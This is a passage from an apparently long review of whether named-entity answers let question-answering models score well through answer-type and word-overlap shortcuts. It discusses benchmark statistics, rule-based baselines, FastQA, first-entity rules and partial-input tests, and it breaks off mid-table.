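# Answer-type shortcuts in extractive question answering: do named-entity answers make benchmarks easier than they appear?

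## Extractive question answering and how the expected answer type narrows the choice

In extractive question answering, a program receives a passage and a question, and it answers by copying a span, a continuous stretch of words, from the passage. The task has been one of the main tests of machine reading since 2016, and programs quickly became good at it. *ReQA* (Ahmad, Constant and colleagues, 2019) reported that models built on BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018, beat people on both versions of the best-known benchmark.

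The value of such a score depends on how the programs get it. The wording of many questions shows what type of answer is expected, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". If the passage contains only one answer of that type, a program can copy the right words without understanding the surrounding text.

A made-up passage is enough to show the problem:

> Anna Holm opened a weaving school in Bergen in 1911 with money from Pieter Vos. Her pupil Clara Lind later moved the school to Oslo, where Emil Krag designed its new building.

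The questions "When did the school open?", "Where did the school move?" and "Who designed the new building?" have the answers "1911", "Oslo" and "Emil Krag". The passage has 32 words and 528 possible spans (32 × 33 / 2), so a program that picked a span at random would almost never be right. But the passage contains only one date, two places and four people. A program that can only recognise dates, places and people would therefore choose from one span for the first question, two for the second and four for the third.

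### Five datasets and two scores

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from five datasets, and they differ in what the person writing the question could see.

The oldest of these datasets is SQuAD 1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it in their own words and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph, each with a plausible wrong span of the right type in the text. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed one group of workers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article and asked them what they wanted to know, then had a second group look for the answers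 in the full text. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took about 95,000 questions that trivia enthusiasts had already written for quiz sites, and only then gathered Wikipedia and web documents containing the answers. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started from real Google queries of eight words or more and had annotators mark the answer, if there was one, on a Wikipedia page from the search results.

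The standard scores, exact match and F1, both come from the original SQuAD work. Exact match is the share of predictions identical to a reference answer after removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the prediction and the reference as bags of words and combines precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction.

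F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "King Charles III" and the program answers "Charles III". Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. Two of the three reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the dataset's F1 is the average over questions. People lose marks this way too. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on the original SQuAD test set at 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches were about where to cut the phrase ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"), and few were real disagreements about the answer.

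Both scores depend only on the words of the answer. A program that answers "Emil Krag" because his is the name nearest to "designed" gets the same score as a careful reader. A wrong name of the right type usually scores zero on both, since "Clara Lind" and "Emil Krag" have no word in common. When names share a word, a wrong answer can get partial credit. For example, "Charles II" gets an F1 of 0.4 against "King Charles III", although they are different kings.

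### What a question word gives away

A named entity is a name of a person, place, organisation, work or the like. Named-entity recognition (NER) software marks the named entities in a text and labels each with a type. It usually counts dates and quantities as entities too, although people wouldn't ordinarily call "1911" a name. This causes a good deal of confusion when people argue about how many answers are "entities".

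The expected answer type is the kind of thing a question asks for. The idea is older than any of the five datasets. Builders of question-answering systems recorded it in lookup tables, and one such table, in *Ranking suspected answers to natural language questions using predictive annotation*, has twenty sample types. It maps "where" to a place, a country or a state, "how many" to a number, "how long" to a duration, and "when" to a year, a date or a time of day. "Who" maps to a person, but also to an organisation ("The US Post Office") or a role ("Doctor"). *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021) has a much later table that uses the labels of a modern tagger. It maps "who" to a person and "when" to a date or time. For "where", it picks at random from a building, a natural location, an organisation or a political place such as a city or country. For "what",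 it lists products and works of art, which cover very little of what people ask with "what".

"What" and "which" questions are harder to classify because the answer type depends on the noun that follows. *Question Answering over Unstructured Data without Domain Restrictions* describes a system that takes the first noun phrase of the question, finds its head noun, and climbs a dictionary of word senses until it reaches a known category. It classifies "In which year did the terrorist attack on WTC happen?" as a question about time. The system in *Boosting Question Answering by Deep Entity Recognition* (2016) goes further: for a question about a Russian submarine, it finds the type "vehicle" and then limits the candidates to submarines. A "what" question can therefore narrow the answer type considerably. For example, the answer to the SQuAD question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on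 the faculty?" is as clearly a person as if the question had begun with "who".

How often this cue appears in a dataset depends on how its questions begin. Ahmad and colleagues counted the first words of questions in the SQuAD training set and in the Natural Questions examples whose answers are single spans within a paragraph. They grouped "in what" and "at which" with "what" and "which".

| Question word | SQuAD (%) | Natural Questions (%) | What the word settles about the type |
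|---|---|---|---|
| what | 47.7 | 15.3 | little, until a noun follows |
| who | 9.6 | 32.6 | a person, sometimes a group or role |
| how | 9.3 | 5.0 | a number after "many", otherwise open |
| when | 6.2 | 20.3 | a date or time |
| which | 5.5 | 2.0 | whatever the next noun is |
| where | 3.8 | 13.1 | a place |
| why | 1.4 | 0.6 | no entity type |
| other | 16.5 | 11.1 | varies |

"Who", "when" and "where" together open 66% of questions in the Natural Questions subset and under 20% of those in SQuAD. Part of the reason may be how Kwiatkowski and colleagues selected queries, since two of their five rules look for queries that begin with one of these words. But they also found by inspection that the rules let through most real questions apart from "how to" ones, so a good part of the skew probably reflects what people type into a search engine. Neither dataset is typical of the field. *English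 Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), a survey that also covers multiple-choice and other formats, reports that "what" is the most common question word, at 22% of all questions, while "where" accounts for 2.3% and "when" for 2%.

Counting questions by their first word also misses some cues to the answer type. *Let Me Know What to Ask* (2019), which describes a question-generation system, points out that "When did WWII start?" can also be phrased as "In which year did WWII start?" A count of questions that begin with "when" therefore misses some whose answer is a date.

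### Do "what", "where" and "who" questions have names for answers?

The common worry that question answering benchmarks are easy rests on a premise that is about half right, that "what", "where" and "who" questions usually have named entities as answers. SQuAD's own statistics show where the premise is wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a parser and a tagger to sort the answers in the development set by type, and Trischler and colleagues did the same for NewsQA.

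| Answer type | SQuAD (%) | NewsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| Location | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Other named entity | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| Date | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Other number | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8 | 22.2 |
| Clause | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Verb phrase | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Prepositional phrase | – | 3.8 |
| Other | 2.7 | 11.2 |

Proper names make up 32.6% of SQuAD answers, and dates and other numbers make up 19.8%. The remaining 47.6% are phrases such as "property damage" and "to avoid trivialization", which no named-entity tagger would mark. In NewsQA, whose question writers had not seen the articles, names make up 28.4% of answers and dates and numbers 12.7%, so well over half fall into neither group.

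Comparing these figures with the question-word frequencies gives a rough upper bound on the share of "what" questions answered by a name. "Who" and "where" questions make up 13.4% of SQuAD. If all of them had names for answers, names would also answer another 19.2% of the dataset's questions. Even if those were all "what" questions, only about 40% of "what" questions (19.2 / 47.7) would have a name for an answer. The true share must be lower, because some "which" questions are also answered by names. This is only an estimate, because it combines training-set questions with development-set answers, and the bound would be higher if many "who" and "where" questions had other kinds of answer. If dates and numbers count as entities, as they do for taggers, and "when" questions are set aside, the bound rises to about 69%. In the ordinary sense of "named entity", though, the premise fails for "what",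 the most common question word in the dataset.

The match between question word and entity type is much more reliable for "who" and "where." *TWEETQA* (2019), which presents a dataset of questions about tweets, describes the answers to these two kinds of question as often named entities. That seems right, but there are exceptions. SQuAD's introductory sample paragraph, about rain and snow, comes with the question "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" The answer, "within a cloud," is a place, but an NER program wouldn't label it. Another SQuAD example asks "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and the answer is students. TriviaQA has a "whom" question about Ronald Reagan's phrase "evil empire" whose answer is the Soviet Union. The question word still narrows the choice for a human reader in each case, but a program that equates "who" or "whom"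 with the tag for persons would reject both "students" and "the Soviet Union."

The premise that named-entity answers make benchmarks easier should also cover "when" and "how many" questions. The shortcut depends less on whether the answer is a name than on whether it belongs to a recognisable type with few members in the passage, and dates and numbers fit that description better than people do. A paragraph about a battle, for example, may name ten people and give one date. Rajpurkar and colleagues observed that a passage usually offers only a few plausible dates or numbers, and many more plausible names. *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation* (2019) similarly notes that "when" questions tend to have fewer potential answers, while "what" questions range over more types and so leave more plausible answers in each passage.

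More recent tagging gives a higher count of entities in the same data because it uses looser matching. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran the open-source tagger spaCy over the SQuAD training set and tried to match every answer to an entity in its passage. They found no match for 30,977 of 87,599 answers (35%). The remaining answers, nearly two thirds, either matched an entity or dropped out for another reason. An answer counted as a match if it contained an entity, sat inside one, or shared half its characters with one, so a long descriptive phrase with a country's name in it could qualify. The stricter SQuAD breakdown gives 52% for names, dates and numbers together. Somewhere between half and two thirds of SQuAD answers are therefore probably at least partly of a type that software can tag.

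TriviaQA's answers are names more often than SQuAD's. By the same method, about 24% of its answers matched no entity, among questions that had a usable passage. Of the answers Ju and colleagues could match and replace, 46% were persons, compared with 20% in SQuAD. Joshi and colleagues checked a sample of 200 by hand and found that 92.85% of answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Not all such titles are names, since Wikipedia also has articles on "barber" and "soup", and for this reason Joshi and colleagues decided against using NER to list candidate answers. The questions are also unusually explicit about type. In the sample, 73.5% contained a phrase for a fine-grained category, such as "which politician" or "what fragrant essential oil", and another 15.5% contained a hint of a broad one.

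### The shortcut and what it is worth to a guesser

Type matching means choosing a span because it has the expected answer type. Any span of this type in the passage, including the answer, is a same-type candidate. A question with exactly one same-type candidate is type-unique, and type matching alone answers it. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, automated the test for type-uniqueness. They tag the passage with spaCy, leave out questions whose answers are not entities, and check whether any other entity has the same type as the answer. In the weaving-school passage, "When did the school open?" is type-unique, and the other two questions are not.

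Most passages have several candidates of the expected type, so a second cue can help. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described a context/type matching heuristic, which selects a span of the expected type that is close to words from the question. Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" One sentence of the passage mentions building activity in palaces and churches in general, and a later one lists two palaces and the church, each followed by a range of years in brackets. A reader has to connect the two sentences to understand why "1688-1692" is the answer, but the heuristic only has to find the years next to "St. Kazimierz Church". Type matching alone would leave three ranges, and a random choice among them would have a one-in-three chance of being correct.

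The heuristic would get all three questions about the weaving school right. It does less well with "Who paid for the school?" The only useful word this question shares with the passage is "school", and Anna Holm and Clara Lind are both nearer to that word than Pieter Vos. To answer correctly, the program has to recognize that opening a school "with money from" someone means that person paid for it.

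There is a simple way to put a number on type matching alone. Imagine a guesser that knows the expected answer type, lists the same-type candidates and picks one at random. For question *i*, let *m* be the number of distinct candidates, and let *r* be 1 if the right answer is among them and 0 if it is not. The guesser's chance on that question is *r*/*m*, and its expected accuracy over *N* questions is the average:

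expected accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ (*rᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

A question with no candidates counts as 0. For the weaving school, "when" has one candidate, "where" has two and "who" has four, so the chances of guessing correctly are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which average 0.58. A guesser choosing among all 528 spans would be right about 0.2% of the time. Real paragraphs are longer. Joshi and colleagues give an average of 122 words for SQuAD, and a passage of that length has 7,503 spans. On the original SQuAD test set, a guesser limited to grammatically complete phrases scored only 1.3% exact match.

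The guesser's expected score has to be calculated for each question and then averaged. In the example, the mean number of candidates is 7/3, and one over that is 0.43, well below the correct average of 0.58. Type-unique questions raise the average because each adds 1 to the sum, while a question with twenty candidates instead of ten lowers the sum by only 0.05. A guesser can therefore score well on a dataset that has many candidates per question on average, if enough of its questions are type-unique.

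The value of *r* matters as much. Adding the question "What kind of school did Holm open?" to the other three lowers expected accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44, because the answer, "weaving", carries no entity tag and *r* is therefore 0 for that question. On a real benchmark, TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues tested a baseline that ignored type and chose at random among the entities attached to a question's Wikipedia pages, which averaged 1.8 per question. It reached only 12.7% exact match, mainly because the answer was seldom on the list. No method restricted to that list could have exceeded 16.3%.

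The result also depends on how fine-grained the types are. With a tagger that has one label for all persons, every person in the passage is a candidate answer to "Which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?", while a program that can tell politicians from chemists has fewer to choose from. Figures based on ordinary NER labels will therefore understate what type matching can do for questions like this, which are the majority in TriviaQA. Tagging errors can have the opposite effect, because a question may look type-unique only because the tagger missed a rival name.

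### Three cues that travel with it

A program may also find the right span through other shortcuts that don't require understanding the passage. These are easy to confuse with type matching because they often select the same words.

Word overlap helps locate the part of the passage that most resembles the question. Shinoda and colleagues define this shortcut as applying when the answer lies in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. Overlap is common in SQuAD, whose question writers had the paragraph in front of them. Ahmad and colleagues found that, on average, 31.7% of the words in a SQuAD question recur in the sentence that holds the answer, against 24.3% in Natural Questions. Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 examples each from SQuAD and NewsQA by hand, and judged that plain word matching would be enough for 39.8% of the SQuAD examples and 32.7% of the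 NewsQA examples. But the task requires an exact span, and overlap only narrows the search to a region of the passage. The statistical model that accompanied SQuAD in 2016 picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but the exact span only about 40% of the time. The expected answer type helps pick out the span within that region, which is why context/type matching combines the two cues, and why a test that disturbs only one of them can miss the other.

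Position is a cruder cue than answer type. If the answers in a training set tend to be in the first sentence, a model can learn to look there whatever the question is. The only date in the weaving-school passage is also in the first sentence, so a model could correctly answer "1911" by using type, using position or reading the passage. Shinoda and colleagues separate the cues by sorting questions into groups in which one cue gives the answer and the others fail.

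A language model may know that Bernadette Soubirous reported the visions at Lourdes before it sees a passage about them. Ju and colleagues built their dataset around this possibility. They replaced her name in a SQuAD passage with "Kiyomori", another name that the tagger labels as a person, so that a model answering from memory would give the original name instead. The replacement does not expose a model that matches types, because "Kiyomori" also has the expected type, and type matching will find it as readily as careful reading would. Passing this kind of test shows that the model used the passage, but not whether it understood the sentence or only looked for a person.

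### Availability, reliance and inflation

"The benchmark is easy because the answers are names" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that the shortcut could answer many of the questions in the dataset. Measuring this property of the data, called availability, requires a tagger, a rule for expected answer types and the formula above, but no question-answering model. The count is only as accurate as the tagger, but anyone with the dataset can repeat it.

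A model relies on the shortcut if its answers depend on it. Correct answers cannot establish reliance, because on a type-unique question a model that reads and a model that matches types produce the same span. The more available the shortcut is, the harder it is to tell from a model's score whether the model uses it. Testing for reliance requires changing the input, for instance by removing the question word or adding a second date, and checking whether the answer changes when it should not. The result applies only to the model tested, so a finding about a network trained on SQuAD in 2017 may not hold for a language model of 2026.

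A score is inflated if it is higher than it would be if the shortcut did not work. Testing this requires a comparison with questions that type matching cannot answer but that are otherwise equally hard, and such questions are difficult to find or make. The guesser's 0.58 does not measure inflation, because a model that can read would have answered many of those questions anyway. If a model scores 90 on questions with only one candidate of the expected type and 90 on otherwise equally hard questions with five, the shortcut has added nothing to its score, however many of the questions type matching could have answered.

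## Systems built on answer type and nearby words

The most direct way to measure availability is to write a program that uses the expected answer type and little else, run it on a benchmark, and count the questions it gets right. Researchers were writing such programs long before SQuAD, because much of question answering worked this way in the late 1990s. Weissenborn and colleagues, who proposed the context/type matching heuristic in 2017, note that older systems often applied something similar explicitly. They cite Lasso, which Moldovan and colleagues built in 1999 for the question-answering contest at TREC, a series of evaluations of text-retrieval software.

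### Rule-based readers, 1999 to 2001

That year's contest had 198 questions and a collection of roughly 500,000 news articles. *Answer Extraction*, by Abney, Collins and Singhal, describes one entry. A search engine found the 50 short passages that best matched the words of the question, and a second program extracted their names, dates and quantities. The system ranked every candidate of the expected type above all others. Among those of the expected type, a candidate earned 10 points for each occurrence in a best-matching passage and 1 point for each occurrence elsewhere. The ranking did not use the wording around a candidate. For "When did Nixon visit China?" the system's top answer was "1972".

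The right answer was among the program's top five for 46% of the questions. The program did much better on questions about persons, locations, dates and quantities (60%) than on the rest (15%), partly because it had no category for things like sums of money. It did worse on dates (45.5%) than on persons (62.5%), probably because fifty passages from different articles contain many dates. One would expect the reverse within a single paragraph, where dates are scarce.

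Two other early systems worked on one short text at a time, which is closer to SQuAD. Both were tested on reading exams written for American children in grades 3 to 6, in which each story comes with five questions, one each for who, what, when, where and why. The systems had to pick the sentence that answers each question rather than the exact words.

The simplest version of *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question. To use answer type, the program added a person symbol to the set of words in a "who" question and to every sentence containing a person's name, so a type match counted as one more shared word. On 300 test questions, word overlap alone found the right sentence 28% of the time, compared with 4–5% by chance. Adding the name symbols raised this to 31%. The best combination, which also used hand-tagged names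 and pronoun resolution and ranked sentences without the expected type lower, reached 36%. Type added little here, perhaps because many sentences in a story mention a person, and the program only had to find the sentence, not the answer phrase within it.

A year later, in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests*, Riloff and Thelen ran a program called Quarc on the same test stories. Quarc gave a sentence 6 points for each verb it shared with the question and 3 for each other shared word, ignoring common function words. It then added points according to rules for each question word.

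| Question word | Main clues besides shared words | Right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| when | a time expression, which a sentence nearly always needed to score at all; the story's dateline | 55% |
| where | a known place name (6 points); a preposition of place (4); the dateline | 47% |
| who | a person's name, if the question contains none (6); a name or a word for a person (4) | 41% |
| what | a few patterns, such as "call" for "what kind" | 28% |
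| why | a position next to the best-matching sentence; "so" or "because" | 28% |
| all | | 40% |

Matching shared words alone, with no extra weight for verbs, gave 27%. As type matching would predict, the results in the table are best for the question words that most narrow down the answer. The lead of "when" is less certain, though. Some of those questions ask when the story happened, and Quarc had special rules that directed it to the dateline for them. Riloff and Thelen also scored the program with an automatic answer key, which accepts the sentence sharing the most words with the published answer. By that key, "when" falls to 28%, while no other question word moves by more than 8 points.

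Neither system had to choose between two names in the same sentence. Light, Mann and colleagues (2001) estimated how hard that choice is in *Analyses for elucidating current question answering technology*, using annotations of 165 TREC questions and 186 questions about children's news stories from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. They considered a random typed guesser that is given a sentence containing the answer, knows the correct answer type, and can recognise every phrase of that type in the sentence, but picks among those phrases at random. It would be right only 59% of the time on TREC and 61% on CBC, or 69% and 70% if questions whose answers had no more specific type than "noun phrase" or "verb phrase" are excluded. It would score 78% and 75% on questions about times, but only 63% and 40% on the category that covers most "who" questions.

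In one example from Light and colleagues, the question is which city Massachusetts General Hospital is in. The sentence lists hospitals and universities in five places, so choosing by answer type alone gives a one-in-five chance of being right. Light and colleagues conjectured that programs would need grammatical relations to do much better. But "Boston" comes directly after the hospital's name, so a program that prefers candidates close to words from the question would find it without any grammar. In another example, the question is when Fred Smith was born, and the sentence contains the
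 statement that he "lived from 1823 to 1897". Choosing the nearest date gives the correct answer, 1823, but would give the same answer if the question were when he died.

### Type score plus context score

Weissenborn and colleagues built a neural network around two cues, the answer's type and the words near it. They call it a bag-of-words baseline because it mostly ignores word order. It scores every span of up to ten words in the passage, in four steps.

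The system first extracts the answer type from the question. This is either the question word ("who", "how many") or, after "what" and "which", the first noun phrase, such as "year" in "what year did". Each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. The network represents the answer type by combining the embeddings of its first and last words with the average embedding of all its words.

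The network then computes a type score for each span. It represents the span in the same way as the type phrase, and adds the average embedding of the five words on each side, because neighbours such as "president" help show what a name refers to. A small trained network compares the two representations and outputs the score. Because the network doesn't use a named-entity tagger, it can learn what answers to "why" questions look like as well as answers to "who" questions.

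The context score measures how many words from the question surround the span. Each passage word gets two marks. One is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 if it does not. The other is a weighted version, which gives partial credit to related words and more credit to words that are rare in the passage. If only identical words counted, the weighted mark would reduce to a simple ratio:

weighted mark = occurrences in the question / occurrences in the passage

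In the weaving-school passage, "school" occurs twice and "designed" once. For a question that contains both words once, each "school" would get 1/2 and "designed" would get 1. The network averages both kinds of mark over the 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of the span, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 averages. The context score is a weighted sum of these averages, with trained weights.

The last step is an addition:

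score(span) = type score(span) + context score(span)

The span with the highest total is the answer. For the question "Who designed the new building?", the words after "Emil Krag" are "designed its new building", three of which are in the question, while none of the five words after "Clara Lind" are. "Oslo" also has "designed", "new" and "building" within ten words, but it should get a low type score for a "who" question. The network does not represent who did what to whom. Its only input from the question is the type phrase and the marks on matching words.

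On the SQuAD development set, this baseline scored 56.2 F1 and 43.8 exact match, ahead of the 51.0 F1 of the statistical model released with the dataset a year earlier. On the NewsQA test set, it scored 36.6 F1. These are the work's best estimates of how well a system can do using only answer type and nearby words, and they are high for a program that cannot interpret a sentence. However, they do not isolate named-entity answers, because the network could also choose common nouns and short clauses, and it learned what answers to each kind of question look like from tens of thousands of training questions.

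### FastQA and the source of its score

The second system, FastQA, can in principle learn more than the heuristic. It uses a BiLSTM, a network that processes the passage word by word in both directions while updating a running summary, so word order affects the result. The input for each passage word includes the two marks described above. An output layer compares every position with a summary of the question and picks the start and end of the answer. Weissenborn and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured each version on the SQuAD development set.

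| System | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words baseline (type score + context score) | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| BiLSTM without marks on question words | 58.2 | 48.7 |
| BiLSTM + yes/no mark | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| BiLSTM + weighted mark | 73.8 | 64.3 |
| BiLSTM + both marks | 74.9 | 65.5 |
| The same + spelling information (FastQA) | 76.3 | 67.6 |

Marking which passage words also occur in the question accounted for 16.7 of the 18.1 F1 points that FastQA gained over the plain BiLSTM. Most of the gain therefore came from words shared with the question, not from answer type. The plain BiLSTM scored only 58.2, although it already had the summary of the question, including "who" or "when". Weissenborn and colleagues did not test a version without access to answer type, so its separate contribution is unknown and could still be large.

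The table also shows how far FastQA is from the bare heuristic. The bag-of-words baseline has both cues but hardly any word order, and the plain BiLSTM has word order but no marks. Both score below 60, while a network with all of these features reaches 74.9. Some of the extra points may come from better type matching, since BiLSTMs were good at recognising named entities, and some from a grasp of sentence structure, but the scores don't show how much each contributes.

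FastQA surprised people at the time by scoring close to its rivals, with 77.1 F1 on the SQuAD test set. On 29 December 2016, when Weissenborn and colleagues submitted it, the official ranking of single models had r-net at 77.9, Bidirectional Attention Flow at 77.3, Dynamic Coattention Networks at 75.9 and Match-LSTM at 73.7. The published systems among these had an elaborate layer that relates each word of the passage to the words of the question, which FastQA lacks. Adding a layer of this kind raised FastQA's test score to 78.9 on SQuAD, but only from 55.7 to 56.1 on NewsQA. The extended version answered 589 SQuAD development questions that the simple one got wrong, but missed 415 that the simple one got right. Weissenborn and colleagues looked for a pattern in question type, length and the reasoning required, and found none. So in 2016, much of the added complexity in these models improved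 SQuAD scores very little. Similar scores don't show whether the rivals used the same shortcut as FastQA.

### FastQA's answers checked by hand

Weissenborn and colleagues examined some of FastQA's answers on the SQuAD development set to find out what the model had learned. They judged that the context/type heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers (88%), and that 35 of 55 errors (64%) came directly from applying it. They concluded that FastQA, and probably other models, "mostly learn a simple context/type matching heuristic".

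The 44 correct answers are weak evidence for this conclusion, since a careful reader would have given them too. The errors are more informative about the network, because on those questions the heuristic and a careful reader would give different answers. For example, FastQA wrongly answered a question about the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives the date of the record high, July 8, 1905, and then, in the same sentence, the date of the record low, January 6, 1913. Both dates have the right type and appear among words from the question, so only the structure of the sentence shows which date belongs to which record.

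Even so, 55 errors is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for 35 out of 55 is about 50% to 75%. There is also no baseline. Wrong answers from almost any competent system, or from a hurried person, will tend to have the right type and appear near words from the question, because such answers are the most plausible mistakes. Showing that FastQA relies on the heuristic more than other systems do would require the same count for their errors. The hand check covered only FastQA, so the extension to "other models" rests on their having similar scores.

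### Rules that return the first entity

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) used a cruder method than Quarc. Their rule matches the first word of the question to an entity type and returns the first entity of that type that the tagger spaCy finds in the passage. "Who" returns the first person, "when" the first date, "where" the first location, and "what" the first organisation, event or work of art. The rule doesn't use the rest of the question, so it combines answer type with position but leaves out nearby words. A second rule returns the first person whatever the question.

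Sen and Saffari compared both rules with BERT, fine-tuned separately on each of five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, NewsQA and QuAC. QuAC consists of dialogues in which one worker asks questions about a Wikipedia article and another answers with spans from it. Sen and Saffari treated each QuAC question as standalone, which partly explains BERT's low score on that dataset.

| Dataset | BERT (F1) | First entity for the question word (F1) | First person (F1) |
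|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 11.3 | 8.8 |

At face value, the question-word rule scores about half as high as BERT on Natural Questions and QuAC, about 40% as high on SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA, and 19% as high on NewsQA. Sen and Saffari conclude from these results that answering some questions takes little more than finding an entity of the right type.

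The SQuAD 2.0 row looks suspicious, however. A rule that ignores the question and always names a person scores 26.7. It should score far lower, because persons make up only 12.9% of SQuAD's answers by Rajpurkar and colleagues' count. Using the question word adds only 3.3 points.

### How blank answers affect the SQuAD 2.0 scores

The unanswerable questions probably explain this. Sen and Saffari scored everything with the official SQuAD 2.0 script, which gives a blank answer full marks on an unanswerable question and zero on any other. Of the 11,873 questions in the development set, 5,945 are unanswerable, so a program that left every answer blank would score 50.1, about 20 points more than either rule. BERT scored 49.5 when Sen and Saffari withheld the questions entirely. They attribute most of the improvement over its score with only the first word of each question to the unanswerable questions.

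They do not state what the system answers when the passage has no entity of the right type, or when a question opens with a word such as "how", for which there is no rule. The answer is probably left blank, since that is the natural choice for a programmer and the scores are hard to explain otherwise. Even if the first-person rule were right every time the answer is a person, it would get only 12.9% of the answerable questions, which are 49.9% of the total, and earn 6.4 points. The only apparent large source of the other 20.3 points is blank answers to unanswerable questions. These would be enough if the tagger found no person in the passages for about 40% of those questions, which is believable for passages averaging 120 words.

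The same reasoning gives a ceiling for the question-word rule. "Who", "when" and "where" open 19.6% of SQuAD questions, and names other than those of people and places answer 15.3%. If the rule got all of these right, it would score 17.4 points (34.9% of 49.9). The first entity will often be the wrong one, so the table below also shows the score if the rule is right half the time.

| Rule | Score | Points from blanks if the entity is always right | Points from blanks if it is right half the time |
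|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 26.7 | 20.3 (76%) | 23.5 (88%) |
| First entity for the question word | 30.0 | 12.6 (42%) | 21.3 (71%) |

These estimates are inferences that apply counts from the original SQuAD to the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0. They ignore partial credit for overlapping words and cases where the tagger labels something else as a person. Accounting for these two factors would attribute some points to real answers instead of blanks, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. A separate reason to favour the higher estimate for the question-word rule is that roughly a third of SQuAD questions begin with a word it does not cover. If the rule returned a blank for those, and unanswerable questions begin in similar ways, this alone would supply about 16 of its 30 points.

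So at least two fifths of the 30.0, and more likely over half, probably has nothing to do with finding an answer. Under the assumptions in the table, the rule would score between 17 and 35 on answerable questions alone. The 30.0 happens to fall inside that range, but it is a nearly useless measure of how often type and position find the answer in SQuAD 2.0.

Blanks may distort results on the other four datasets as well. Sen and Saffari included unanswerable questions in all of them but do not report how many, so the same calculation isn't possible. One possible sign of distortion is that the first-person rule does far worse on TriviaQA than on SQuAD 2.0. Passage length seems to explain this gap better than Sen and Saffari's suggestion that TriviaQA's answers have more varied entity types, since among the answers that Ju and colleagues could match to an entity, persons were more than twice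 as common in TriviaQA as in SQuAD. TriviaQA passages average 746 words, so nearly every one will mention a person. The rule therefore rarely returns a blank, and the first of many people is seldom the right answer.

### From a rule's score to a claim about a model

When a simple system scores well, that is good evidence that the shortcut is available in the dataset. The bag-of-words baseline scored 56.2 on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. This shows that many of that dataset's questions can be answered using only answer type and nearby words, and no later model can change that. A low score is less conclusive, because a better version of the same system might score much higher. For example, Sen and Saffari's rule would return "Anna Holm" for every "who" question about the weaving school, while a rule that also used nearby words would find Emil Krag.

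Sen and Saffari conclude from their experiments as a whole that models pick up simple heuristics based on word overlap or entity types. However, the scores of their rules are weak evidence that stronger models rely on entity types. BERT's 73.5 on Natural Questions and the rule's 35.9 are averages, so they don't show whether BERT did well on the same questions as the rule. Even if it did, it could have answered them by reading. At least 37.6 of BERT's 73.5 points, about half, must come from something the rule does not do, which could be comprehension or the use of nearby words.

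A more informative test would compare the rule and the model on only the questions the rule gets wrong. A model that depends on the shortcut should often give the same wrong answer as the rule, and do so more often than a person or a differently trained model. Weissenborn and colleagues came closest with their 55 errors, which covered one network from 2016. Sen and Saffari report no such comparison for BERT.

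## Tests that remove part of the question or scramble the passage

Another way to find out what a trained model needs is a partial-input test, which removes part of the input and checks which questions the model still answers correctly. If the question is cut to "Who" and the model still selects the right span, it did not need the rest of the question. The version best suited to studying answer type keeps only the first word or two of the question, which often reveal the type but little about the subject.

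*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one expression of time, "November 2014". In their test, Bidirectional Attention Flow (BiDAF), a 2016 network that scored about the same as FastQA on SQuAD, gave this answer both to the full question and to the single word "When".

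### The first words of the question

Sugawara and colleagues ran the test on 12 datasets, of which five were extractive, five had multiple-choice answers and two had free-form answers. They trained a model on the full questions of each dataset, then cut the test questions to their first four, two or one tokens (words or punctuation marks). The table gives BiDAF's F1 on the extractive datasets. AddSent is a version of SQuAD with distracting sentences added to the passages.

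| Dataset | Average question length (tokens) | Full question | Four tokens | Two tokens | One token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
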